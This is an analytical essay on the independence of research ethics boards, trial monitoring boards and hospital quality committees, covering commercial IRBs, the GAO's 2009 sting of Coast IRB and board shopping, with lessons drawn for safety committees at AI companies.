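# Does the Independence of an Oversight Committee Matter? Evidence from Research Ethics Boards, Trial Monitoring Boards and Hospitals, Applied to AI Labs

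## What these committees do and what independence means

An oversight committee is a group that checks an organisation's work for possible harm and can advise, or sometimes order, the organisation to stop. Universities, hospitals and drug companies have run such committees for decades. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now have them too, and call some of them independent.

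Choosing the members of an oversight committee is awkward because the committee may one day have to stop its own organisation from doing something it badly wants to do. Employees understand the work, but their pay, careers and friendships depend on the people they would be stopping. Outsiders have less to lose by refusing, but they tend to know less, and somebody inside the organisation usually picks them, pays them and decides what they see.

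### The four committees

An institutional review board (IRB), usually called a research ethics committee outside the United States, reviews research on human participants before it starts. About 1,800 American organisations run some 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

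A researcher sends the board the study plan and the consent form. The members decide whether the study keeps risks low, whether those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether the researcher is choosing participants fairly, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. These tests come from the Common Rule, the regulation that US agencies apply to research they fund or carry out. The *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), allows an IRB to approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. The IRB can also suspend a study later if the researcher breaks its conditions or participants come to unexpected serious harm. University officials may not overrule a refusal, though they may block a study the IRB has approved.

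A data safety monitoring board (DSMB), also known as a data monitoring committee, does its main work once a trial is running. In 1967 an outside advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended formal committees to watch trial results as they built up. Its reasoning, as FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001) recounts it, was that people who design and run a trial may not be fully objective about early signs of trouble. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States.)

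In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. The sponsor, the company or agency that pays for the trial, should not see results split by treatment group while the trial is under way. The DSMB does see these interim results, so its members can notice if deaths are higher among patients on the drug, which pooled totals would not show. A board can have as few as three members, and most consist of doctors and at least one statistician. After each look at the data, the board recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor decides whether to take the advice, according to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA regulations require a DSMB only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but the agency strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious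 illness.

A hospital's governing board is responsible for the whole hospital and often delegates detailed safety work to a board quality committee. Every month or quarter, the committee reviews infection rates, deaths, serious mistakes and patients' complaints, so most of what it reviews has already happened. Unlike an IRB, it rarely has to make a single yes-or-no decision. On most matters it makes recommendations and the full board decides. Doctors and hospital executives often attend, and some can vote.

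An AI safety committee is a body inside or attached to an AI company that reviews the risks of training, using or releasing a model. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the company's board. Before the company releases a model, members might review tests of whether it can help with cyberattacks, as well as the safeguards the company plans. This work resembles an IRB's, but it becomes closer to a DSMB's after release, when reports of accidents and misuse come in. The company's charter for the committee largely determines whom it reports to and whether its decisions are binding.

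The comparison with IRBs fails in one respect, because the two kinds of committee are concerned with different people. Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, so they focus on the people in the study. An AI safety committee has to think mostly about people who never agreed to take part.

### Who must sit on an IRB

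Of the four, the IRB has the most detailed membership rules. The Common Rule requires at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific, at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and at least one who is unaffiliated, meaning that neither they nor their immediate family have ties to the institution. A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money, career or loyalty, that could influence a judgement meant to serve something else. A member with a conflict of interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it, except to give information the board requests.

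The FDA's rule for the trials it regulates contains the same four requirements and also bars a board whose members all come from one profession (*§ 56.106 Registration* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, current in June 2026). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes trial standards for regulators in many countries, recommends a similar minimum but is stricter about voting. It says only members independent of both the investigator and the sponsor should vote. Taken literally, that would stop a hospital's staff from voting on a trial the hospital sponsors.

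Under the Common Rule, an American board can approve a study without its unaffiliated member present. A full meeting needs a majority of the members, including a nonscientist, and a study passes if a majority of those present approve it. A five-member board can therefore meet with three people and approve a study on two votes, both from employees of the university that wants to run it. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, an explanation from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS), reads the attendance rule the same way and adds that the chair can be absent too. The chair or one experienced member can approve some low-risk studies alone, but only a full meeting can refuse one.

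These rules may change. Gill (2026) reported in September, in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, that HHS was working on amendments to the Common Rule. HHS had not yet published the proposed text, and the plans Gill describes concern consent and "undue influence" rather than committee membership.

### Five kinds of independence

People use the word "independent" for several different things. GAO, for example, calls an IRB independent if it is not part of an institution that conducts or sponsors research. This definition doesn't cover who pays for the reviews, so a board that meets it may still depend on fees from the people whose studies it judges.

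Asking five separate questions is clearer. The table answers them for a typical university IRB and for a DSMB in a drug company's trial.

| Kind of independence | University IRB | DSMB in a company's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation: where do members work, and what other ties do they have? | Mostly at the university; the rules require only one outsider | Outside the sponsor, with no current financial tie to it beyond their fee and no other role in the trial |
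| Appointment: who picks and removes them? | Usually the university | Usually the sponsor or the committee that manages the trial |
| Money: who pays them? | Usually the university | The sponsor |
| Information: who supplies their evidence? | Mainly the researcher who wants approval | A statistician, preferably from outside the sponsor, who prepares results by treatment group |
| Authority: does their decision bind? | Yes, if they refuse | No |

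The DSMB column follows the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, which is nonbinding, so actual boards can differ. Even a board that meets every recommendation is independent in affiliation but not in authority. Its members can all be outsiders, see data the sponsor cannot see, and agree that the trial should stop, but the sponsor can still continue it. An IRB made up almost entirely of employees can refuse a study, and its refusal is binding. Which committee is more independent therefore depends on which of the five kinds of independence is meant.

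Even an IRB, which can refuse to approve a study, cannot make an institution allow one. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, interviewed people who run American IRBs, and one of them described a study that a university's president and administration had disallowed. Health policy researchers wanted to use the records of university employees to see whether lower-paid staff had the same access to health care as higher-paid staff. The university cited the confidentiality of the records, but the interviewee saw a conflict of interest, because the study might have shown that the university treated its own staff unequally. In a case like this, the public might be better off with more research than the institution wants. An AI company could likewise decline to run a safety test whose result it would rather not have, and a committee with a veto over releases could not make the company run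 it.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Researchers could easily settle which kinds of independence matter if they could measure how well a committee protects people. No one can do this yet for IRBs. GAO found no validated measure, so researchers have had to study the question indirectly.

Interviews are better for finding out what happens than how often it happens. Klitzman interviewed 46 people, for about two hours each, from 34 of the 240 institutions that received the most NIH money. One co-chair compared a researcher's visit to the board to a locker room, with the men "chumming around", and wondered whether a board of colleagues could be as strict with friends as a regional board of strangers. This is a believable account of how affiliation might soften a review, but it comes from one person, who did not know how much such friendships affected the board's work. Most of the 46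 were chairs or administrators and only one was an ordinary community member, so the study tells us little about how outsiders see these boards. Klitzman calls the approach "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

A survey can measure such things if enough members answer and those who answer resemble those who don't. But members report on themselves, and they may not want to admit that a friendship or a consulting fee swayed them, or may not know that it did.

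Researchers who sit in on meetings avoid part of this problem, because they can record who speaks, who raises a concern and whether the board then asks for a change. But they can't see how the same meeting would have gone with different members, and members may behave better than usual because they are being observed.

One advantage of vote records is that committees don't make them for researchers. The Common Rule requires IRBs to keep minutes showing attendance and the number of votes for, against and abstaining, but it doesn't require them to record how each member voted. When a committee's records do name the voters, a researcher can compare how one person votes with and without a tie to the company concerned. This is much more informative than comparing two different people, who may disagree for other reasons. Vote records don't show whether a decision was right, and a unanimous vote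 may have followed a long argument.

In an undercover test, investigators send a board a made-up study with serious flaws and see whether the board approves it. One approval proves that this failure can happen, but not how often it does. It is also weak evidence about whether membership matters, unless boards with different members receive the same study. GAO suggests using mock protocols (invented study plans), a related method, as one way to measure how well IRBs work.

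Many studies of hospital boards compare a large number of hospitals at one point in time. Researchers record who sits on each board or which committees it has, then check whether hospitals with a certain feature have lower death rates or better quality scores. Unlike most research on IRBs, these studies measure outcomes for patients, but they are weak evidence that the board's features caused those outcomes.

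A field experiment is the best remedy for that weakness. Researchers randomly choose which working committees get a single change, such as a different form for declaring members' financial ties. With enough committees, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. However, few organisations would let their directors be chosen at random, so experiments are more practical for testing procedures than membership.

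Field experiments give the strongest evidence on whether membership changes results, followed by vote records that track the same people across cases, and then by one-time comparisons of hospitals. Observation, surveys and interviews rank lower because they are better for working out how an effect might arise than for showing that there is one. An undercover test is hard to rank because it can prove that a failure occurred without showing what caused it.

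The hospital comparisons are weak evidence because hospitals with a board quality committee may have lower death rates for other reasons, such as their size. In an invented example, 50 hospitals are large and 50 are small. Forty of the large hospitals and ten of the small ones have a committee. Because the large hospitals have more specialists, 2 in every 100 patients die at each of them, compared with 3 in every 100 at each small hospital, and the committees have no effect on either rate. The hospitals with a committee then average 2.2 deaths per 100 patients, and those without one average 2.8. The committees would appear to save six lives per thousand patients, although the whole difference comes from hospital size.

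A researcher who knows the size of each hospital can compare hospitals of similar size, which removes the gap caused by size. This only works for things somebody has measured. A chief executive who cares about safety might set up a quality committee and also hire more nurses. If the extra nurses are the reason fewer patients die, a researcher without staffing data will wrongly credit the committee.

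The quality of a hospital's care can also affect who sits on its board. A hospital that has just had a scandal may bring in outsiders, and a study done that year would link outsiders with bad care. Or people with reputations to protect may turn down seats at badly run hospitals, which would make outsiders look more useful than they are. Researchers with figures from only one year mostly have to guess which explanation is right, but they can rule some out if they have figures from before and after a change in board membership, both for hospitals that made the change and for similar ones that did not.

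## Choosing who runs and pays for the review: in-house and commercial ethics boards

A hospital that wants to take part in a drug trial can send the study plan to its own IRB or to a company that reviews research for a fee. Most members of the in-house board work for the hospital. The company's reviewers do not, but the company makes its money from sponsors who want their studies approved.

### The conflict in each arrangement

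An in-house board belongs to an institution that gains from the research the board reviews. Trials bring in money, the institution may have investments in the sponsor, and the researcher is often a colleague of the board members.

Commercial reviewers don't have those ties, but their company profits from each review and so has a reason to seek more of them. GAO also points to possible conflicts if the company sells trial-design advice to the sponsor, or if its investors have money in the firms that sponsor research.

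Both kinds of board try to keep these interests away from their members. GAO asked 11 organisations that run IRBs, six independent and five in-house, how they do it. Five of the six independent organisations keep anyone involved in the company's business operations off the board, and some forbid members to own shares in the company or see its finances. Four of the five in-house organisations exclude people who bring in research money, such as a vice president for research. These measures are voluntary, because neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules require an IRB to manage its parent organisation's conflicts of interest.

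These barriers are worth having, but their effect is limited. A member who never sees the accounts is less likely to favour a large client, but the company can still lose that client after a refusal, and it decides which members to keep.

Commercial boards are faster. At four commercial boards that gave GAO figures, the first review came after about a week, compared with three to eight weeks at three in-house boards. Final approval took about three weeks at two commercial boards and 18 weeks at two in-house ones. These samples are tiny, and a faster review isn't necessarily less careful. Commercial boards can pay their members and often meet at least once a week. In-house boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs, and those at universities sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as check its safety.

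In-house boards did look more thorough in one respect. Four of the five routinely visited research sites or had colleagues do so, compared with two of the six independent boards. But when those four reviewed studies for other institutions, none of them made routine visits. Distance from the research may therefore explain the difference just as well as profit does.

### How commercial boards came to review half of new-drug research

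Independent boards, which in GAO's count include nonprofits, make up only 2% of American IRBs. They reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, overtaking universities, which reviewed 42%. The pandemic may have exaggerated the change, since universities and hospitals had cut back their own research. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of all investigational drug research. Both grew by buying rivals with private equity money.

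Sponsors had been paying for more trials since the 1980s and wanted quicker answers. Federal policy also helped commercial boards. In the past, each hospital in a large trial usually had its own IRB review the plan. Since 2020, most HHS-supported research at more than one American institution has had to use a single board for all its sites, and commercial companies have the most experience with that work. The change avoids a lot of duplicated effort, but it also means that one board's mistake can affect every site in a trial.

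Federal inspectors visit few boards of either kind. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA did about 133 inspections a year, covering roughly 13% of the organisations that run IRBs. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for research that HHS supports, averaged seven a year, or less than 1% of the IRBs it oversees. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations. It had not done so earlier partly because it was unsure of its authority over independent boards.

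According to GAO updates through December 2025, the FDA found that independent boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. Inspecting every IRB every five years would take more than 300 visits a year, three times what the FDA currently manages, so it now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years and to set no timetable for the rest. OHRP has also been working on a better way to choose which boards to inspect, but says staff cuts are slowing it down.

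### The undercover test of 2009

GAO had already tested some independent boards. Its investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher and a product called Adhesiabloc, a liquid to help women heal after surgery, which surgeons would pour into the abdomen. They also forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that the product matched several of the FDA's own examples of high-risk devices and that the study plan was deliberately vague.

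According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), each patient would receive a litre of the liquid, 97.5% of which was not identified in the plan.

The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, chosen because they seemed to require the least paperwork. Two boards objected. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, but there were none. Its manager later said she had worried about infection, and an employee called the plan "junk". A member of the other board called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it. GAO withdrew both applications because its investigators lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions.

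The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for a consent form in simpler language and approved the study by seven votes to none. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". Nobody at Coast checked the investigators' false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, or asked for the animal results. The chair later told congressional staff that she had voted for the study without reading the whole plan, relying on the doctor who had reviewed it. None of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence.

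Less than three weeks after the hearing, Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new participants into existing ones. It was then overseeing about 300 studies, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). The agency called its action precautionary and said it had no specific knowledge that participants in Coast's other studies lacked protection. By the end of April Coast was shutting down, Koustas (2009) reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*. It planned to transfer its trials to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

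Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, had told the hearing that the company's business side had nothing to do with its reviews, but an earlier case casts some doubt on that. Global Key Solutions' *FDA Warning Letter*, which summarizes the agency's findings from a 2007 inspection, describes an advertisement that Coast's full board had disapproved. An inexperienced member then reviewed the advertisement alone, under an expedited procedure that did not apply to it. The chair had not designated that member, according to *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews*, and the chief executive at the time, Dueber's predecessor, had no authority to designate anyone.

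### What three boards can prove

One approval from three boards can't establish how common such failures are, and Dueber was right to complain that GAO should have tried 40 or 50. Even if the investigators had picked the three boards at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1% to 91%. They instead looked for boards with light paperwork, which may also review studies less thoroughly.

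The test also can't show whether commercial boards are worse than in-house ones, because GAO didn't send the plan to any in-house board. The three boards may have judged slightly different applications. Kutz testified that investigators had given the false FDA clearance to "the one IRB", and Coast cited that clearance in its minutes as a reason to skip a risk assessment. The false clearance probably does little to excuse Coast, because its reviewing doctor had told colleagues that a lack of FDA approval would not change his recommendation.

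The two refusals matter as much as the approval, because they show that payment by the sponsor does not force a board to approve a study. Those two boards also depended on client fees, and they still turned down a new client.

Edward Markey, a member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, cited Coast's records at the hearing. They showed that the board had approved all 356 studies it reviewed over five years, with one dissent in 2,492 individual votes. Dueber said the list was incomplete and that Coast had overturned some approvals after audits. A perfect approval record is hard to interpret without knowing what changes the board asked for first, because a strict board that sends every weak plan back for revision could have a similar record. The near-absence of dissent is more worrying, although members may settle disagreements before they vote.

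### Shopping for a lenient board

Kutz confirmed at the hearing that the two refusals would not have stopped a real company from using Coast's approval. Joanne Less of the FDA replied that such a risky device would also have needed the agency's permission. But that safeguard works only if the company applies for permission, and the fake company had already forged an FDA clearance.

When a sponsor can submit a study to one board after another, the most lenient board matters more than the average one. Suppose that each board has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain bad study. A sponsor who must use one assigned board has a 10% chance of getting approval, while a sponsor who can try five has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if the boards make their mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same flaws, trying more of them helps the sponsor less. This calculation assumes that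 no board lowers its standards to win business, and the chance of approval is higher if some do.

In 2002 the FDA considered requiring researchers to tell each new board what earlier boards had decided. It dropped the idea in January 2006, concluding that board shopping either did not happen or was not a big enough problem to need a rule. Less told the hearing that the agency had received 55 comments, that companies often have legitimate reasons to approach several boards at once, and that sharing every earlier review could overwhelm boards in large trials. The last objection would be weaker against a rule that covered only refusals. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, complained that most of the comments came from the industry and that the FDA had simply accepted them.

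Coast used the FDA's retreat in its advertising. It sent GAO's fake company a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study". According to the small print, customers were now free to have another board review the same study at the same time, and if they preferred the other board, Coast would destroy its records of the study. Dueber said that the coupon dated from before his arrival and that Coast no longer used it. He told the committee that shopping was a real problem and that boards needed a shared database of submissions.

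GAO's investigators also tested the companies that hire review boards. They set up a fake IRB with a mailbox for an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" Five companies enquired, and a sixth sent in documents for a trial involving invasive surgery. Asked why the board had been chosen, a research coordinator mentioned its low price and quick turnaround. Companies may want a fast review without wanting a lenient one, and a handful of enquiries cannot show how common either wish is. But at least one company was ready to entrust its participants' safety to a board it had hardly checked.

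### The argument over profit

Scholars already disagreed about whether commercial ethics boards should exist at all. In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended commercial review, while Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott argued against it.

Emanuel called profit status "a tax designation, not a quality indicator" and said no data linked it to review quality. He argued that university boards have conflicts of their own. Their members judge colleagues, many resent the unpaid work, and their employers want the money, prestige and new drugs that trials bring. Many of these boards also charge companies about as much as commercial boards do. As evidence that commercial boards were at least as good, he pointed out that they made up four of the first eight organisations to win full accreditation. He also noted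 that the FDA had sent only one warning letter to a for-profit board, compared with hundreds to boards at nonprofit institutions.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. In-house boards far outnumber commercial ones, so they would receive most of the warning letters even if both kinds broke the rules equally often. Accreditation mainly checks policies and paperwork. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in another letter headed *Research Ethics Boards*, also found an error. Emanuel had written that OHRP called on Western Institutional Review Board (WIRB), a large commercial board now part of WCG, to re-review studies at universities whose research OHRP had suspended. OHRP's director told Shamoo and Woeckner that this had never happened.

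Lemmens and Elliott objected to commercial boards having sponsors as clients, because sponsors provide all of a board's income and can take their next study elsewhere if they dislike its decisions. The two also gave examples of boards with much closer ties to sponsors, including one owned by the wife of a vice president at the company whose trials it approved. Emanuel answered that three anecdotes were not enough to condemn every commercial board. He was right, because they don't show how often such boards fail.

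But Lemmens and Elliott had an argument that did not depend on how often boards fail. They wrote that there is usually no way to tell whether money swayed a particular member, so conflict-of-interest rules keep people out of situations where it might. The real disagreement was that Emanuel wanted evidence of worse reviews before treating commercial boards differently, while his opponents thought the conflict was reason enough. Their position is more persuasive when nobody can measure the harm, because the evidence might then never come. It doesn't establish whether commercial or university boards have the worse conflict, though, and Lemmens and Elliott accepted that university boards had serious ones too.

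Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), members of a Canadian commercial board, answered Lemmens and Elliott, also under the heading *Research Ethics Boards*. They wrote that their company's owners had no vote, and that members held no stake in the business and were paid for their time whatever they decided. These rules answer the charge that reviewers sell approvals well, but they do little to address the worry about repeat business, since the company still needs sponsors to come back. Lemmens and Elliott replied that the board had approved a trial of a drug that suppresses the immune system, in which several participants caught tuberculosis. Critics had faulted the board for not requiring basic screening. This is one case, and it does not show that money affected the review.

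By Emanuel's own account, nobody had directly compared the two kinds of board by 2006. GAO's later inspection figures come closest to such a comparison. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all its IRB inspections. The highest rate, 10%, was among boards attached to research foundations and to businesses that don't provide medical care. These figures weigh against Emanuel's view, but they don't settle the question. The most common serious problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which may be poor evidence of how safe participants were. The FDA also doesn't inspect a random sample of boards. If independent boards accounted for about 5% of its 1,599 inspections, the 7% would represent only five or six cases.

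### Paying reviewers without letting the client choose them

The two sides of the 2006 debate proposed similar remedies. Emanuel had proposed that regional organisations with no ties to the researchers review research. Lemmens had argued for regional committees since the 1990s, and several European countries already had them. Basel went furthest, after a 1999 investigation into a company that was recruiting asylum seekers for drug trials. Investigators found consent forms in languages the participants did not understand. The doctor in charge had no licence and was also the local director of the commercial board that approved the research. The authorities then gave approved boards exclusive jurisdiction, so that a sponsor could not look for a more lenient one. They approved no commercial boards, and the Swiss Supreme Court upheld the rules.

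Basel changed both who could run a board and whether sponsors could choose one. The second change probably matters more. A board that is paid whatever it decides earns nothing extra by approving a particular study, but it can still hope for future fees. Suppose a board charges $5,000 a review and has a client with 20 studies a year. If one refusal drives that client away, the board loses $100,000 a year. Its members may not know this, but the person who renews their contracts will. If the client has to use that board, the board loses no money by refusing.

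Under exclusive jurisdiction, a slow or unreasonable board faces no competition, and a researcher with a good study has nowhere else to go. A milder rule would let sponsors change boards but require them to show the new board any earlier refusal and the reasons for it. Sponsors could still reward lenient boards with more work, but it would be harder for a board to approve a bad study without knowing that others had found serious faults in it.

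An AI company that hires an outside firm to review its models faces the same choices. If it can pick a new reviewer for every model, each reviewer has a reason to please the company. Appointing one reviewer for several years and committing the fees in advance would weaken that reason, especially if the company could not end the contract early over an unwelcome finding. The reviewer might still soften its findings as renewal approached, so a single long term would be safer than a series of short ones. An internal committee does not have to win clients, but a manager can reassign its members without having to find a new supplier.

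## Choosing members: colleagues and outsiders

The professors who sit on a medical school's IRB are nearly all researchers. In a national survey published in 2003, 94% of faculty members who had recently served on an IRB had also recently done research, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Who Sits on Institutional Review Boards?* These members judge the studies of colleagues who may later sit on the board and judge theirs. The obvious remedy is to add members from outside.

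It is hard to say whether the membership of a research ethics board affects its decisions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies of members' expertise, selection and training. Thirty-two were surveys or interviews, none was an experiment, and few examined this question.

### Loyalty to colleagues

Klitzman's interviews show how ties between colleagues can make it harder for board members to criticise studies. On one board, a resident (a doctor still in training) reviewed studies from his own department and told his seniors what was wrong with them. The board told him he could withdraw, because his department might not like a junior doctor "rattling cages". He carried on, but not everybody would. In another of Klitzman's articles, *From anonymity to "open doors"*, a scientist new to a board was appalled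 by a colleague's badly planned study but would not talk to him about it. "We just kind of limped along with it," the interviewee said.

Some boards keep reviewers' names from researchers for this reason. That can protect a junior member from an angry professor, but only if the field has enough reviewers that researchers can't guess who reviewed their study. At one institution, for example, the cancer researchers know who reviews the cancer studies.

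The pressure can also come from the institution. An interviewee said his university had very specific rules for professors' conflicts of interest but none for its own, even though its hospital stood to gain from some of the research. He said people were "reluctant to open up that box". Klitzman calls such conflicts "indirect financial" because the money goes to a member's colleagues or employer. Members would not report them on a form that asks only about their own shares and fees.

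Rivalry is a problem too, since a member can use a review to hold up a competitor. Klitzman doubts that favours and grudges cancel out, and for participants they clearly don't, because being too hard on a rival's harmless trial does nothing to protect the patients in a friend's dangerous one.

The Common Rule keeps conflicted members out of a review, but Klitzman found that members often decide for themselves whether they are conflicted. Boards also disagree about what withdrawal means. One lets conflicted members stay for part of the discussion and leave before the vote, while another lets them take part in the discussion but not vote. The chair of the second board opens each meeting by promising that nothing said will leave the room, but this is less reassuring when a friend of the researcher is taking part.

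However, sending away everyone who knows the researcher would be a mistake. Many boards would lose too many members, along with some important knowledge. The board whose co-chair complained of a "locker room" had a member from a research group that wanted to give a drug to healthy volunteers. The plan looked "a little crazy" until he explained it. The board was still tough on his group's studies, and the co-chair thought his presence had helped on balance. A sensible compromise is for the chair to decide which members are too close to a study, and for those members to answer questions and then leave before the others discuss it.

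### Who the outsiders are

Boards usually call their unaffiliated members "community members", but on many boards these members are less like a jury than the name suggests. Drawing on the same 46 interviews, Klitzman (2012) reported in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that boards often find them by word of mouth and that they tend to be well educated and retired. His examples include a malpractice lawyer and a former director of research at local institutions.

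One community member had previously been her IRB's administrator, then left and returned as its chair. While serving as a community member, she managed the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed. *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020) describes how its author joined a board at Ochsner, a medical institution where he had once worked, after talking to his own doctor, who ran the board. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years and had served on IRBs for 25 of them.

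These people may be excellent reviewers, but they are outsiders mainly in that the institution doesn't currently employ them, and they owe their seats to somebody inside. Some chairs also seem to want something other than scrutiny. One praised the clergymen on his board for telling their congregations about the good work researchers were doing, which helped recruit participants. Klitzman points out that this can create its own conflict of interest.

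The best-known survey of how lay members feel about the job is Sengupta and Lo (2003), *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*. They picked 20 IRBs at random, 11 agreed to take part, and 32 lay members answered questions by telephone. Working with the scientists had been a positive experience for 94%, but 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by them, so at least 26 of the 32 reported both. One member with a research background had asked whether anyone had checked if two adverse events were due to patients not taking a drug as instructed. "They kind of look at you like you just landed from Krypton," he said, as quoted in *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, from the trade publisher Relias Media.

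The 32 had served for 8.4 years on average, and people who found the meetings unbearable had probably left, so the survey may understate the problem. But according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (2023), 28 nonscientists on the NIH's own boards said that they contributed actively and that others listened to them, so being ignored doesn't seem to be an inevitable part of the role.

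### What outsiders say in meetings

A team led by Charles Lidz recorded IRB meetings to find out what members do, rather than what they remember doing. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) covers one meeting of each of 20 IRB panels, with two panels at each of ten large medical research institutions. The team transcribed the recordings and coded each speaking turn by speaker and topic. The meetings covered 104 applications, according to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*.

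*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that at eight of the centres, the chair and the lead reviewer (the member assigned to examine a study most closely) contributed substantially to the discussion, while the other members hardly contributed.

Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, looked at the outsiders separately. Community members attended 17 of the recorded meetings, which suggests that three panels met without one. The team also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members were seldom lead reviewers and were hesitant about the job. They were less active than other second or third reviewers, but played a "markedly greater role" when they had no assignment. Perhaps they feel obliged to deal with the science when assigned a review, and can otherwise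 speak up about whatever seems wrong.

Community members were also more likely than others to raise confidentiality when they were assigned as reviewers. When unassigned, they concentrated on what the consent form told participants. Their comments on consent may add less than they seem to, because the boards discussed consent in 98% of their reviews anyway. Their comments on confidentiality may be more valuable if the scientists would otherwise have skipped the subject.

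Counting remarks doesn't show whether any of them changed a study. In one case, at the University of Utah, researchers changed the wording of a consent form after a panel of community members reviewed it, according to AAHRPP, which accredits research review programmes. But in an older survey summarised by the National Academies, IRBs often altered consent forms, and on average this made them no more readable or complete. This is discouraging, since 94% of the lay members in Sengupta and Lo's study named simplifying consent forms as their main contribution.

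Rothstein and Phuong (2007) gave questionnaires to 284 members of 27 IRBs at their meetings, as Rothstein told Relias Media in *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations*. According to Klitzman's summary, unaffiliated members were less likely than the doctors and nurses to call protecting confidentiality very important to them. That seems to contradict the recordings. One explanation is that members raise what they feel able to raise, which may not be what they consider most important. A retired teacher, for example, can see without medical training that a list of patients' names is a risk.

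Outsiders may also judge risk differently. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. A board of only professionals might not notice that disagreement.

Most of these studies combine unaffiliated members with nonscientists, which is a serious flaw for anyone interested in independence. Klitzman argues that the two should be kept apart. A hospital social worker is not a scientist but depends on the hospital for a salary, while a statistician from another city has no such tie and can follow every table. When a "community member" keeps quiet about a drug's side effects, the more likely cause is a lack of training, and the member's lack of ties to the hospital may be irrelevant. An AI company would probably choose outside experts for its safety committee, and these studies provide very little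 evidence about how such people behave.

### Why a quiet member may still matter

Candilis and colleagues found that board members without an assignment rarely spoke. They reasoned that it is difficult to argue that such members matter, and concluded that smaller boards might review studies just as well. This may well be true of one more professor on a board that already has many, but the argument is less convincing for a board's only outsider.

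An outsider's presence may change how other people behave. A doctor who would tell six other doctors that a risk is "the usual" may explain it properly if a schoolteacher is at the table. A researcher may simplify a consent form before submitting it, knowing that a layperson will read it. In both cases the outsider improves the review without speaking, and someone studying a recording would credit another person. The effect could also be harmful, if members soften their criticism of a colleague in front of a stranger, and the recordings can't detect that either.

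An outsider might also matter only rarely. If one review in 100 contained a serious problem that only the outsider noticed, researchers who recorded 104 reviews would have about a 35% chance (0.99¹⁰⁴) of seeing no such case. They might then conclude that the outsider was useless. And a lack of discussion may just mean that a study is straightforward, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) points out.

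Votes are no help in judging outsiders' influence, because IRBs rarely report split decisions, as Stark (2012) notes in *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*. The result would be unanimous whether an outsider had persuaded everyone or given up.

For a better test, a board could choose at random which meetings its outsiders attend, and researchers could compare the changes it asks for with and without them. US rules would allow this because they don't require the unaffiliated member to attend.

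Experiments of this kind are feasible. Karpowitz and Mendelberg put people into groups of five with different numbers of men and women and had them decide how to share their earnings. In groups that decided by majority vote, women did a proportionate share of the talking only when they held four of the five places, according to BYU Magazine's *When Women Don't Speak*. On 87 school boards, outnumbered women used 72% of their fair share of chances to speak, BYU News reported. These figures concern gender rather than affiliation, so they don't carry over to IRBs, but they do show that a group's make-up can affect who talks.

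### How many outsiders, and in what role

One outsider is too few, if only because that person may not turn up. The only community member on Abilene Christian University's sole IRB attended irregularly and gave no feedback, according to Relias Media's *Finding the best role for community members*. The National Academies reported that two national advisory bodies have recommended drawing at least 25% of members from the public. On a board of 15 that means four people, enough for one to back up another. No study shows that 25% is the right number, and four people who feel intimidated may speak up no more than one would. But a second outsider takes little effort to add and makes it easier to object.

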